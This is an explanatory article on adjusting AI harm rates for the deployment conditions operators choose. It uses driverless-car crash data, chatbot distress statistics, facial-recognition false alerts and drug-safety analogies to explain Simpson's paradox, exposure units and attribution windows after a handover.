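# Adjusting AI harm rates for the deployment conditions operators choose

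## What a harm rate is and how deployment choices change it

A *harm rate* is the number of defined harmful events involving a system, divided by the amount of use in which those events could have occurred. Companies, regulators and safety researchers use harm rates to describe AI systems already in service, such as crashes per million miles for driverless cars, harmful replies per million conversations for chatbots, and missed tumors per thousand scans for software that reads medical images. The rate depends partly on the system and partly on where, when and for whom operators choose to run it. For example, a car has fewer chances to crash on a quiet suburban street at noon than in a crowded downtown in the rain. Adjusting a harm rate for deployment conditions means working out how much of it comes from those choices. Statisticians have done the same with death rates since the 1840s, because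 populations differ in age much as AI deployments differ in difficulty.

### The basic terms

Driverless taxis are a convenient example because their crashes and mileage are unusually well recorded. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, examines crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles for the company Waymo, a harm rate of about 1.28 crashes per million miles.

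A harm rate depends on how the harm is defined. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, from all companies, met that test, so counting every scrape would have produced a far higher rate for the same cars.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in the denominator, here the 50 million miles. It is often harder to obtain than the number of harms. US federal rules require companies to report automated vehicles' crashes but not their mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS stands for "automated driving systems") notes that only a few operators have a usable denominator, and compares the types of crashes instead of their rates. Incident reports are very hard to interpret without exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and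 colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count mixes the true frequency of harm per use, the scale of deployment, and people's readiness to notice and report harm. A count may double in a year only because twice as many people use the product.

The *operator* is the company or institution that decides where, when and for whom an AI system runs. Waymo operates its own cars. A hospital that buys scan-reading software is its operator, even though another company wrote it.

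*Deployment conditions* are the features of a use that affect its risk and are present before the system acts. A road's speed limit is a deployment condition, but the car's speed just before a crash is not, because the system chose it. The *deployment mix* is the share of total use that falls under each set of conditions. In 2024, about 53% of Waymo's driverless miles in its three main cities were in Phoenix, 34% in San Francisco and 13% in Los Angeles, based on the mileage that Teoh and colleagues reproduce from Waymo's reports.

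A *stratum* is a group of uses with the same recorded deployment conditions, such as all driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024. Trips in the same stratum can still differ greatly in conditions that nobody recorded, such as fog.

The *crude rate*, such as Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles, is all harmful events divided by all exposure, with no adjustment for the deployment mix. The *benchmark* is the harm rate of the alternative, usually people doing the same task. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports that human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 crashes per million miles, which puts Waymo 68% below its benchmark. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall gap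 would probably have been smaller if Waymo had driven most of its miles in San Francisco.

### The crude rate as a weighted average

The dependence on the mix follows from simple algebra. Number the strata 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for each stratum $i$ let $d_i$ be the number of harmful events and $n_i$ the exposure. The stratum's own harm rate is $r_i = d_i / n_i$, so its events number $r_i n_i$. The crude rate $R$ is total events over total exposure:

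$$R = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{\sum_i r_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad \text{where } w_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

The crude rate $R$ is the average of the stratum rates $r_i$, weighted by the deployment mix, which is the share of use $w_i$ in each stratum. The $r_i$ come from how the system performs in given conditions, while the operator, together with customers and regulators, sets the $w_i$. A change in either one changes $R$, and nobody can tell from $R$ alone which one changed.

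Take two invented systems that do the same job. System A causes 2 harms per million uses in easy conditions and 10 per million in hard ones. System B causes 1.5 and 8. B is better in both. But A's operator runs it in easy conditions 90% of the time, while B's operator does so only 40% of the time. If each system handles 10 million uses, the totals come out like this:

| | Easy conditions | Hard conditions | All uses |
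|---|---|---|---|
| System A: uses | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| System A: harms | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| System A: harms per million | 2 | 10 | **2.8** |
| System B: uses | 4 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| System B: harms | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| System B: harms per million | 1.5 | 8 | **5.4** |

The formula gives the same crude rates: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 for A, and 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.4 for B. B looks almost twice as dangerous as A, even though its harm rate is lower in both conditions. Of B's 54 harms, 48 come from hard conditions, where A did only 10% of its work.

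### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the observation to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. People who studied mortality had noticed it earlier in the 19th century. *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, a 1995 guide by Curtin and Klein from the US National Center for Health Statistics, illustrates the mortality version with two hypothetical communities. One has lower death rates in all three age groups (20, 40 and 60 per 1,000, against 30, 50 and 70 in the other). But its crude death rate is higher, at 50 per 1,000 against 40, because 60% of its people are 65 or older, compared with 10%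 in the other community.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of known cases ended in death in Italy than in China, even though the share was higher in China within every age group. As with systems A and B, the mix of cases explains the reversal, because the people infected in Italy's known cases were older.

A full reversal can happen only if the deployment mixes differ, since with identical mixes a system that is better in every stratum is better overall. The better system's highest stratum rate must also exceed the other system's lowest, because a crude rate always falls within the range of its own stratum rates. B's crude rate must lie between 1.5 and 8, and A's between 2 and 10. These ranges overlap widely, so the order can flip. If B's rate in hard conditions were 1.9, below A's lowest rate of 2, no deployment mix could make B look worse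 than A.

In the running example, the overlap is large because conditions affect the harm rate much more than the choice of system does. Switching from easy to hard conditions multiplies the rate by about five, while switching from A to B cuts it by only 20% to 25%. Even a moderately harder mix can therefore make B look worse than A. If A's operator stays at 90% easy use, this happens once hard conditions make up more than 20% of B's use.

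The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites simulations in which full reversals appear in fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables. This offers little reassurance here, because operators do not assign conditions to systems at random, and the entry cautions that the estimate depends on its sampling assumptions. A much smaller difference in deployment conditions can also distort a comparison without reversing it. Suppose B's operator runs it in easy conditions 85% of the time, close to A's 90%. B's crude rate is then about 2.5, some 12% below A's, although B is at least 20% better in each condition, so the crude rates rank the systems correctly but badly understate the difference between them.

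The same arithmetic applies to one system followed over time. Suppose A's engineers cut its harm rate by a fifth in both conditions, to 1.6 and 8, and the operator responds by lowering the share of easy use from 90% to 70%. The crude rate rises from 2.8 to about 3.5, an increase of about a quarter, even though the system is safer in both conditions. US mortality statistics show the same pattern. Between 1979 and 1995, the crude death rate rose from 852.2 to 880.0 per 100,000 because the population aged, while the rate adjusted to a fixed age distribution fell by about 13% (Anderson and Rosenberg, 1998, *Age Standardization of Death Rates*).

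### Where the deployment mix comes from

An AI operator's crude harm rate can mislead without anyone intending it to, as the American death rate can, simply because the operator is cautious. A company with an unproven system will usually start where mistakes are least likely and expand as its confidence grows. Waymo opened its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and kept its driverless cars off freeways throughout the years that Teoh and colleagues studied. Phoenix's share of driverless miles in the three cities fell from 100% to about half. If San Francisco's streets produce more crashes per mile than Phoenix's, that expansion raised the fleet's crude rate with no change in the cars.

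Regulators determine part of the deployment mix. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise, then owned by General Motors, carry passengers in driverless cars. The permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph, and not in heavy rain or fog. It is not clear whether those limits made Cruise's miles easier or harder than average, because empty streets and low speeds should make driving easier, but darkness and drunk drivers should make it harder. Cruise applied for wider permission that December, and the CPUC authorized service throughout the city at all hours. Such a change can alter a deployment mix within weeks, even if the software stays the same.

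Customers determine many of the deployment conditions that operators don't choose. A taxi company drives where its riders want to go. A chatbot that becomes popular with teenagers or people in distress will have riskier conversations than the same model inside an accounting package, even if nobody at the company planned it.

These choices can make an operator's system look safer or more dangerous than it is. An operator that picks easy work gets a low crude rate. A hospital that sends its software only the scans its radiologists find puzzling gets a high one, even if the software is excellent. Cautious choices can also make a system look worse. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, according to TechSpot, so Waymo gave up some of the safest miles by staying off them. A comparison with human driving on all roads would have put Waymo at a disadvantage. Teoh and colleagues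 avoided this by removing freeway miles and freeway crashes from the human data.

### Three questions that people put to one number

Harm rates cause confusion partly because readers want different things from them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should start from the claim or decision at stake and then choose a measure, but that they usually start from whatever data exist. Its main example is California's record of disengagements, which occur when a test car's automation gives up control or a human takes over. Each company picked its own routes and testing strategy, so its rate of disengagements per mile reflected those choices as well as the quality of the car. Commentators were tempted to rank companies by this rate, although the state agency that collected the reports did not offer them as a comparison between companies.

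For harm rates, at least three questions need separating.

An engineer choosing between A and B for a new job wants to know how good each system would be under the same conditions. The stratum rates show this, and B's is lower in both strata. The crude rates of 2.8 and 5.4 are nearly useless for this comparison.

A city council, an insurer or a hospital manager may care only about how much harm a service causes as it runs today. For them the crude rate is the right number, and adjusting it would be a mistake. Anderson and Rosenberg make the equivalent point about mortality, that the crude death rate represents the average risk in a real population and an adjusted rate does not. Uses of system A carried less risk on average than uses of system B. A's operator achieved this by choosing easy work, but the reduction in risk was still real. The average hides the risk to users in hard conditions,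 who faced a rate of 10 per million with A and would have been better off with B.

*Is it safer than the alternative?* Answering this requires choosing an alternative and measuring its harm rate under the same conditions. Waymo is usually compared with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard, but a reasonable one for a passenger who would otherwise have driven home carefully. The answer can differ from the answer about quality. B does better than A in both conditions, but it could still do more harm than the people it replaces if they are very good at the hard cases, and comparing A with B would not show this.

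## What counts as one use

A harm rate needs a unit of exposure, and the choice of unit can change which of two systems looks safer. The unit should count opportunities for the harm. A driverless taxi can hit a pedestrian on any mile it drives, so total miles are a suitable unit for pedestrian injuries. But it can injure a passenger only while carrying one, so a rate of passenger injuries should leave out the empty miles between rides. If an operator included them, its rate would fall whenever its cars drove farther between rides, even though passengers were no safer. Lin and colleagues discuss this problem under the heading "The Denominator Defines the Question" and treat exposure as part of what an evaluation measures, not as a correction to add later.

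### Miles, trips and hours

Two hypothetical taxi services each complete a million trips. The downtown service averages 2 miles per trip at 10 mph, and the suburban one averages 10 miles at 25 mph.

| | Downtown service | Suburban service |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 2 million | 10 million |
| Hours | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Crashes | 8 | 20 |
| Crashes per million miles | **4** | **2** |
| Crashes per million trips | **8** | **20** |
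| Crashes per million hours | **40** | **50** |

The suburban service has half as many crashes per mile, but 2.5 times as many per trip and 25% more per hour, and all three figures are correct.

Miles work well for comparing a driverless car with a human driver on the same journey, as long as both cover about the same distance. Suppose a driverless car takes routes 20% longer to avoid awkward left turns, but has as many crashes per trip as a human driver. Its crashes per mile would be about 17% lower even though no one would be safer, so trips are the better unit here. Trips also suit harms that occur at the start or end of a ride, such as a passenger opening a door into a cyclist's path. Hours make more sense for a car that spends much of its day standing in traffic, where another driver can run into it while it covers no distance.

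### Messages, conversations and users

The right unit of use for a chatbot depends on how the harm happens. A single reply can give someone dangerous instructions, so the message is a sensible unit for that harm. Encouraging a delusion usually takes a long conversation, or many conversations over several weeks, so the conversation or the user is a better unit.

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The company estimated how often signs of distress appear, both per weekly user and per message:

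| Sign of distress | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the shares of users showing signs of a mental health crisis to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. It got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Psychosis sounds negligible when it is counted by message instead, at one message in 10,000.

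The two units differ because most users, including most users in distress, write mainly about other things. Let $p$ be the share of users who show a sign in a given week, $k$ the average number of messages in which each of them shows it, and $m$ the average number of messages that all users send. The share of messages showing the sign, $q$, is then

$$q = \frac{p\,k}{m}$$

For psychosis or mania, $q/p$ is 0.01/0.07, or about one seventh. If the average user sent 35 messages a week (an invented number), a user with these signs would show them in about five messages. This is rough, because the published 0.01% could have been rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%.

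The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used different definitions for the two figures. The user figure (0.15%) covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure (0.05%) also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A message can therefore count toward the 0.05% even if its author is not among the 0.15%. The share of users would presumably be higher under the broader definition, but OpenAI did not publish that figure.

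A rate per user also needs a time period. The 1.2 million figure covers one week, so the number affected over a year must be larger unless the same people show signs of a crisis every week.

These figures measure what users write, so none of them is a harm rate. They are closer to deployment conditions than to harm done by the system. Many of these users were probably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and the figures don't distinguish them from users who became distressed, or more distressed, because of earlier conversations with it.

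A harm rate would count bad replies, and OpenAI published less about those. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common in real use, but did not give the original rate. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

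Even if the failure rate were known, the choice of denominator would matter. If 2% of replies to messages with suicidal signs were bad, there would be 20,000 bad replies per million such messages but only 10 per million messages overall, since such messages make up 0.05% of the total. The first number is the useful one for judging how well the model handles people in danger.

Those messages are hard to count accurately. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches all 100 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 1,100 messages, roughly 1,000 of them by mistake, so the uncorrected share would be 11 times too high. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change.

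Newer prevalence figures are hard to find. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users as of September 2026. If the share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent were the same as in 2025, that would be more than 1.5 million people a week, but the share may well have changed.

### Dilution by harmless uses

Growing use of ChatGPT is one reason to expect the per-message shares to change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. If people in crisis write about their distress as much as before, every additional message about something else, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, lowers the share of messages that show distress.

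The same thing happens to harm rates. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users who send 200 million messages a week, and it harms 1,000 people a week, or 5 per million messages. The company then builds the chatbot into a spreadsheet program, and the same users send another 800 million messages a week, all harmless. The rate falls by 80%, to 1 per million, but the chatbot still harms 1,000 people a week.

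Counting users solves the problem in this case, because the rate stays at 100 per million users. But suppose the spreadsheet program also brings in 30 million new people who never use the chatbot for anything else. The rate then drops to 25 per million users, even though the number of people harmed is still 1,000.

A more reliable remedy is to count only uses that offer a real opportunity for the harm. If all the harm arises in 2 million messages a week on sensitive subjects, the rate is 500 per million sensitive messages, however many spreadsheets people make. This is a stratum rate, and dilution is a shift in the deployment mix toward a stratum where the harm rate is zero. However, somebody must decide which messages are sensitive. A category drawn too narrowly will miss harms that start in ordinary conversations, and an operator that wants a flattering rate can choose the category, or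 add harmless uses, to produce one.

### False alerts per face and per alert

Live facial recognition (LFR) is a useful second test because we can calculate two very different rates from the figures police publish. Cameras film people walking past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity exceeds a set threshold, officers receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person. The harm here is a false alert, which can lead officers to stop someone who is not on the list.

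*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the London Metropolitan Police's announcement of an annual report, credits the technology with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the report gives 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%, or roughly one per 300,000 faces. The South West Londoner, a local news site, calculated from the force's deployment records that 0.56% of all alerts in 2025 were false, or about one in 180.

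The rate per face matters to an innocent person deciding whether to worry about walking past the van, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that the system flagged the wrong person.

The two rates can differ widely. The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, tried LFR at London stations in 2026. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the system had produced one false alert and no correct ones after scanning 330,000 faces. That is about 3 false alerts per million faces, much the same as the Met's rate, but 100% of alerts were false. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from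 the technology.

In the Met's own pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, also with a single false alert, according to *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The false alert rate per face looks almost the same in Croydon as at the stations, although a rate based on one event in each place is very rough. But the Croydon cameras led to at least 37 arrests, so at most about 3% of alerts there can have been false.

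The difference arises because the number of correct alerts depends on how many people on the watchlist pass the camera, which depends on where the police put it and whom they put on the list. A rate per alert therefore reflects both how often the software makes mistakes and where the operator uses it. The South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Better software may explain much of that fall, but putting cameras where more wanted people pass, changing the watchlists or using a different threshold could also have contributed.

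The Met's deployment records give both possible denominators, faces and alerts. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 12 alerts, all correct, from an estimated 18,285 faces in Ilford on January 6, and 2 correct alerts from 5,940 faces in Harlesden two days later. Both deployments used the same threshold and watchlists of almost the same size. Adding one false alert at each site would have made the share of alerts that were false 1 in 13 in Ilford and 1 in 3 in Harlesden.

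The total also counts faces rather than people, so a commuter who passes a camera every morning adds to it each time. Someone who looks like a wanted person may trigger repeated false alerts, while most people never trigger any. A low false alert rate per face can therefore still mean a high risk for a few people.

### Matching events to exposure

Even with a sensible unit, a rate is meaningful only if its events and exposure cover the same people, places, dates and level of severity.

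Eight of the 10 false alerts in the Met's annual report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, which the Met said was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Whether that is right depends on what share of the scanned faces belonged to black people. If half did, and the software was equally accurate for everyone, eight or more out of 10 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter did, the chance would be about 1 in 2,400.

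Reporting periods can differ without anyone noticing. *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, a 2026 statement, gives 12 false alerts for "last year", while the force's annual report gives 10. This is probably because the statement covers the calendar year 2025 and the report runs from September to September.

Abraham and colleagues found larger mismatches in their April 2026 study. They compared 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised the correlation only to 0.199. The researchers also used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion".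 The two sets of labels agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.062 out of 1.

The researchers then divided the 39 incidents in the database between December 2020 and November 2024 by the 23.4 million autonomous test miles that companies reported in California over that period, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. This rate is hard to compare with the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. The researchers caution that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. The database also includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. The mileage covers only four years of a series that starts in 2014, so there is no denominator for the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes of 2016 and 2018. Severity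 is also poorly recorded, since neither of those crashes received the top severity rating.

Some of the incidents are not crashes. One, from May 2021, consists of allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. It falls within the four years, so it is presumably among the 39, but test miles in California don't measure the opportunity for misleading advertising.

The rate of 1.67 is best ignored because it is hard to tell whether it is too high or too low. Incidents from other states raise it, and gaps in news coverage lower it. The database never held more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions.

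California is unusual in collecting both collisions and miles. In 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued the Standing General Order, which covers certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance but leaves out mileage. Lin and colleagues list other weaknesses: early reports may be incomplete or unverified, companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and several reports may describe the same crash.

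Researchers who want a crash rate have to get the mileage from another source. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper on insuring driverless cars, Jang (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026. He removed duplicate reports and left out cities without a reliable mileage figure. For the denominator, he estimated 116 million miles from totals Waymo had published at various dates, and divided them among the cities by each city's share of all miles up to December 2025.

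That last step probably distorts the city rates, because using shares of all past miles gives too much weight to Phoenix, where Waymo has driven longest, and too little to places where it has expanded recently. Jang's estimates are 2.90 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.15 in Austin. If Austin had 10% of the miles in those months instead of the assumed 6.3%, its rate would be about 6.4.

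Jang's overall rate is 5.59 crashes per million miles, more than four times the 1.28 that Teoh and colleagues' figures give for Waymo's earlier driving. A difference in the severity of the crashes counted could explain most of the gap, so the cars did not necessarily become worse. Jang included minor crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues kept only the 22% that met their police-report test. Taking 22% of Jang's rate gives about 1.2, though the close match is partly luck because the 22% covers several companies and earlier years.

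## When the reason for using AI also predicts harm

Doctors decide who gets a drug, so a drug's harm rate depends on their choices, much as an AI system's depends on its operator's. COX-2 inhibitors, for example, are painkillers that are easier on the stomach than older drugs such as ibuprofen. Doctors were therefore more likely to prescribe them to patients already at risk of stomach bleeding. Those patients would have bled more than others on any painkiller, which could make the new drugs look like the cause. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, use this example to explain *confounding by indication*, the bias that arises when the reason for choosing a treatment also predicts the outcome. (An indication is a medical reason to treat.)

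A hypothetical example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a COX-2 inhibitor halves everyone's risk of bleeding compared with an older drug, from 20 to 10 per 1,000 among high-risk patients and from 2 to 1 per 1,000 among the rest. If 80% of the COX-2 inhibitor's users are high-risk and only 20% of the older drug's users are, the crude rates are 8.2 per 1,000 for the COX-2 inhibitor and 5.6 for the older drug, so the safer drug appears to cause 46% more bleeding.

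The arithmetic is the same as for systems A and B. But here the doctors' reasoning produced the unequal mix, so anyone who knows that reasoning can predict which drug will look better in the crude rates.

Antidepressants can appear to cause suicides in the same way, because severe depression both leads doctors to prescribe them and raises the risk of suicide. A chatbot that attracts people in distress can likewise appear to cause harm that comes from the distress itself.

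### Steering risky cases away

Doctors can also keep high-risk patients off a drug, which makes the drug look safer than it is. Researchers call this confounding by contraindication, or *channeling*, although channeling can also mean steering patients toward a drug.

*Propensity Score Estimation to Address Calendar Time-Specific Channeling in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Dusetzina, Mack and Stürmer, 2013) looked for channeling among 20,626 Florida Medicaid patients who started one of several newer antipsychotics. In late 2003, the US drug regulator warned that these drugs could cause metabolic problems, which raise the risk of heart disease. Medical societies then named olanzapine as one of the two riskiest. Over the whole study, 8.5% of new olanzapine users had diabetes, compared with 11.5% of patients starting the other drugs. Doctors were already steering diabetic patients away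 from olanzapine before the warning. The steering grew stronger over time for patients with high blood pressure, whose odds of getting olanzapine were 5% lower than other patients' in 2001–2002 and 19% lower in 2004–2005.

The researchers then matched olanzapine users with similar patients on other drugs, which made the recorded risk factors nearly equal. The estimated effect on heart disease barely changed. Olanzapine users had 4% less heart disease before matching and 3% or 7% less afterward, depending on the method. The researchers suggest that risk factors missing from the insurance records may have still biased the result, though the channeling may also have been too mild to matter.

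AI systems usually get the easier cases, so their crude harm rates tend to have the same bias as olanzapine's. A hospital that sends its software only the most puzzling scans is an exception, closer to the COX-2 case.

### Operators, users and systems all select cases

Doctors mostly decide which patients get a drug, but the operator, the user and the AI system itself can all select which tasks the AI handles, and each creates a different bias.

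The operator sets the service area, the hours and the rules on who may use the system. For automated driving, these limits should fall within the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Snow makes crashes more likely, and the operator keeps its cars off the road because of it. AI driving is therefore associated with fewer crashes, even if the AI drives no better than people do.

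Drivers turn on automation when the road ahead looks easy, and crashes are less likely on easy roads. Suppose a driver-assistance feature has no effect on crashes. There is 1 crash per million miles on easy roads and 5 on hard roads, and drivers cover equal distances on each. They use the feature for 80% of easy miles and 20% of hard ones. The crude rate is then 1.8 crashes per million miles with the feature on and 4.2 with it off, so the feature appears to prevent 57% of crashes even though it has no effect.

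Users do not always choose easy conditions, though. A tired driver may turn on the automation because they are tired, which would bias the comparison against the automation. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA's summary of an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software, describes a close review of 106 crashes. In about a quarter of them, the main factor seemed to be that drivers were using the software in conditions where the owner's manual warns of limitations, such as in rain or off the freeway.

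An AI system affects which cases it handles when it refuses a task or hands it back partway through. Suppose scan-reading software declines the hardest 10,000 of 100,000 scans and passes them to radiologists. The software misses 90 tumors in the 90,000 scans it reads, or 1 per 1,000, while the radiologists miss 60 in the 10,000 they receive, or 6 per 1,000. Difficulty caused both the refusals and many of the misses, so comparing these rates is weak evidence of who reads scans better. A fairer test would compare all 150 misses with the number of tumors radiologists would have missed if they had read all 100,000 scans.

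Handing a task back partway is harder to analyze because the system may have created the difficulty. A car might drift toward a barrier and then return control to the driver. The danger at that moment results from how the system drove, so it is not a deployment condition, and adjusting for it would hide harm that the system caused. In a medical equivalent from Hammad and colleagues, high blood pressure raises the risk of a heart attack, but researchers studying a drug that raises blood pressure should not adjust for it.

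### Who is charged with a crash after a handover

If a crash counts against whoever had control at impact, a crash in which Autopilot gives up control just beforehand counts as human driving. NHTSA faced this problem when it investigated 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. It found that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. Fortune (2022) reported this as though it were true of every crash, which an average cannot establish. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds before impact.

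The alternatives are to attribute to the system any crash within a set time after it was in control, or any crash on a trip that it began. Suppose a fleet's trips all begin under automation and total 50 million miles. The system drives 40 million of those miles, and people drive the other 10 million after handovers. There are 80 crashes: 40 with the system in control, 20 within five seconds after a handover, 8 between five and 30 seconds after one, and 12 later in the trip. People driving the same trips from start to finish would have 1.4 crashes per million miles.

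| Counting rule | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In control at impact | 40 | 40 million | **1.0** | 29% lower |
| In control within 5 seconds of impact | 60 | 40 million | **1.5** | 7% higher |
| In control within 30 seconds of impact | 68 | 40 million | **1.7** | 21% higher |
| Began the trip | 80 | 50 million | **1.6** | 14% higher |

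The same fleet looks much safer than human drivers under one rule and more dangerous under the other three. The middle rows leave out the few miles that people drive within the window, and including them would lower those rates slightly.

In real crash reports, the choice of rule has come to affect the count less over time. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles that had been driving themselves at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. A human safety driver had control at impact in 39% of them in 2021, but in only 4% in the first half of 2025, when most of the cars had no safety driver. Counting only crashes in which the automation was in control at impact would therefore include about 60% of these crashes in 2021 and about 95% in the first half of 2025. This would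 make the crash rate appear to rise by more than half even if the rate under a 30-second rule had stayed the same.

The crashes this rule leaves out may also be unusually informative. Espeland's data include 303 sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction. The other vehicle hit the test car in 285 of them, and a human had control of the test car in 22 of those, or 8%. The test car hit the other vehicle in the remaining 18, and a human had control of the test car in 9 of those, or half. Perhaps the safety drivers took over because the automation was about to hit something, or perhaps their own steering caused the collisions. The numbers are small and don't show which explanation is right.

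### How long the window should be

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the US crash-reporting rules, uses a 30-second window. It also covers crashes in which someone tried to switch the system on during that time and the car prevented it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers, asked NHTSA to shorten the window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation. Tesla uses five seconds in its own safety statistics, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. NHTSA rejected the change in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), citing the time a handover takes and the risk of mode confusion, in which a driver misunderstands whether the car is driving itself.

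Research on drivers gives some support to the longer window. Engineers at the University of Southampton asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated driverless car at 70 mph, with no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (*'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). People would probably react faster in an emergency, but a five-second window could still end before a slow driver had taken over.

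Many crashes also begin to develop more than five seconds before impact. In a later report on the Tesla investigation, NHTSA estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. A five-second rule would not attribute the crash to a system that encountered such a hazard and disengaged six seconds before impact.

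A long window has the opposite fault of including unrelated crashes. At 60 mph a car covers 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. A driver who turns off the automation to leave the freeway, then hits a parked car 25 seconds later, may have made a mistake that had nothing to do with the system. A regulator looking for defects can accept a few irrelevant reports to catch the relevant ones, but irrelevant reports inflate a harm rate.

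### The intention-to-treat rule

Clinical trials avoid choosing a window by using the *intention-to-treat* rule. Researchers count every patient in their assigned group, including those who stop treatment. Patients often stop because they are getting worse, so leaving them out would make a drug look better than it is. The equivalent for AI is to attribute to the system every harm on a task it began, as in the last row of the table. The denominator must then include all the exposure from those tasks, even the part that people handled.

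*A Closer Inspection of Tesla’s Autopilot Safety Statistics* (2018), an essay archived by the AI Incident Database, argues for an even broader rule, which counts all miles driven in cars that have Autopilot, whether or not it is on. Drivers are likely to take over on curves, on roads with faded lane markings, or in bad weather. The essay attributes any extra crashes in those conditions to the limits of what Tesla designed Autopilot to handle.

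This is a good argument for counting by who began the task, but the rule can also make a dangerous system look safe. If automation drives one mile of a 30-mile trip, a system with ten times the human crash rate raises the trip's expected crashes by only 30%, assuming risk is otherwise even along the route. An intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering or starting a system. Engineers may care more about the harm rate if the system had completed every task it began, which corresponds to what medical researchers call the *per-protocol effect*. Estimating it requires adjusting for why each handover happened.

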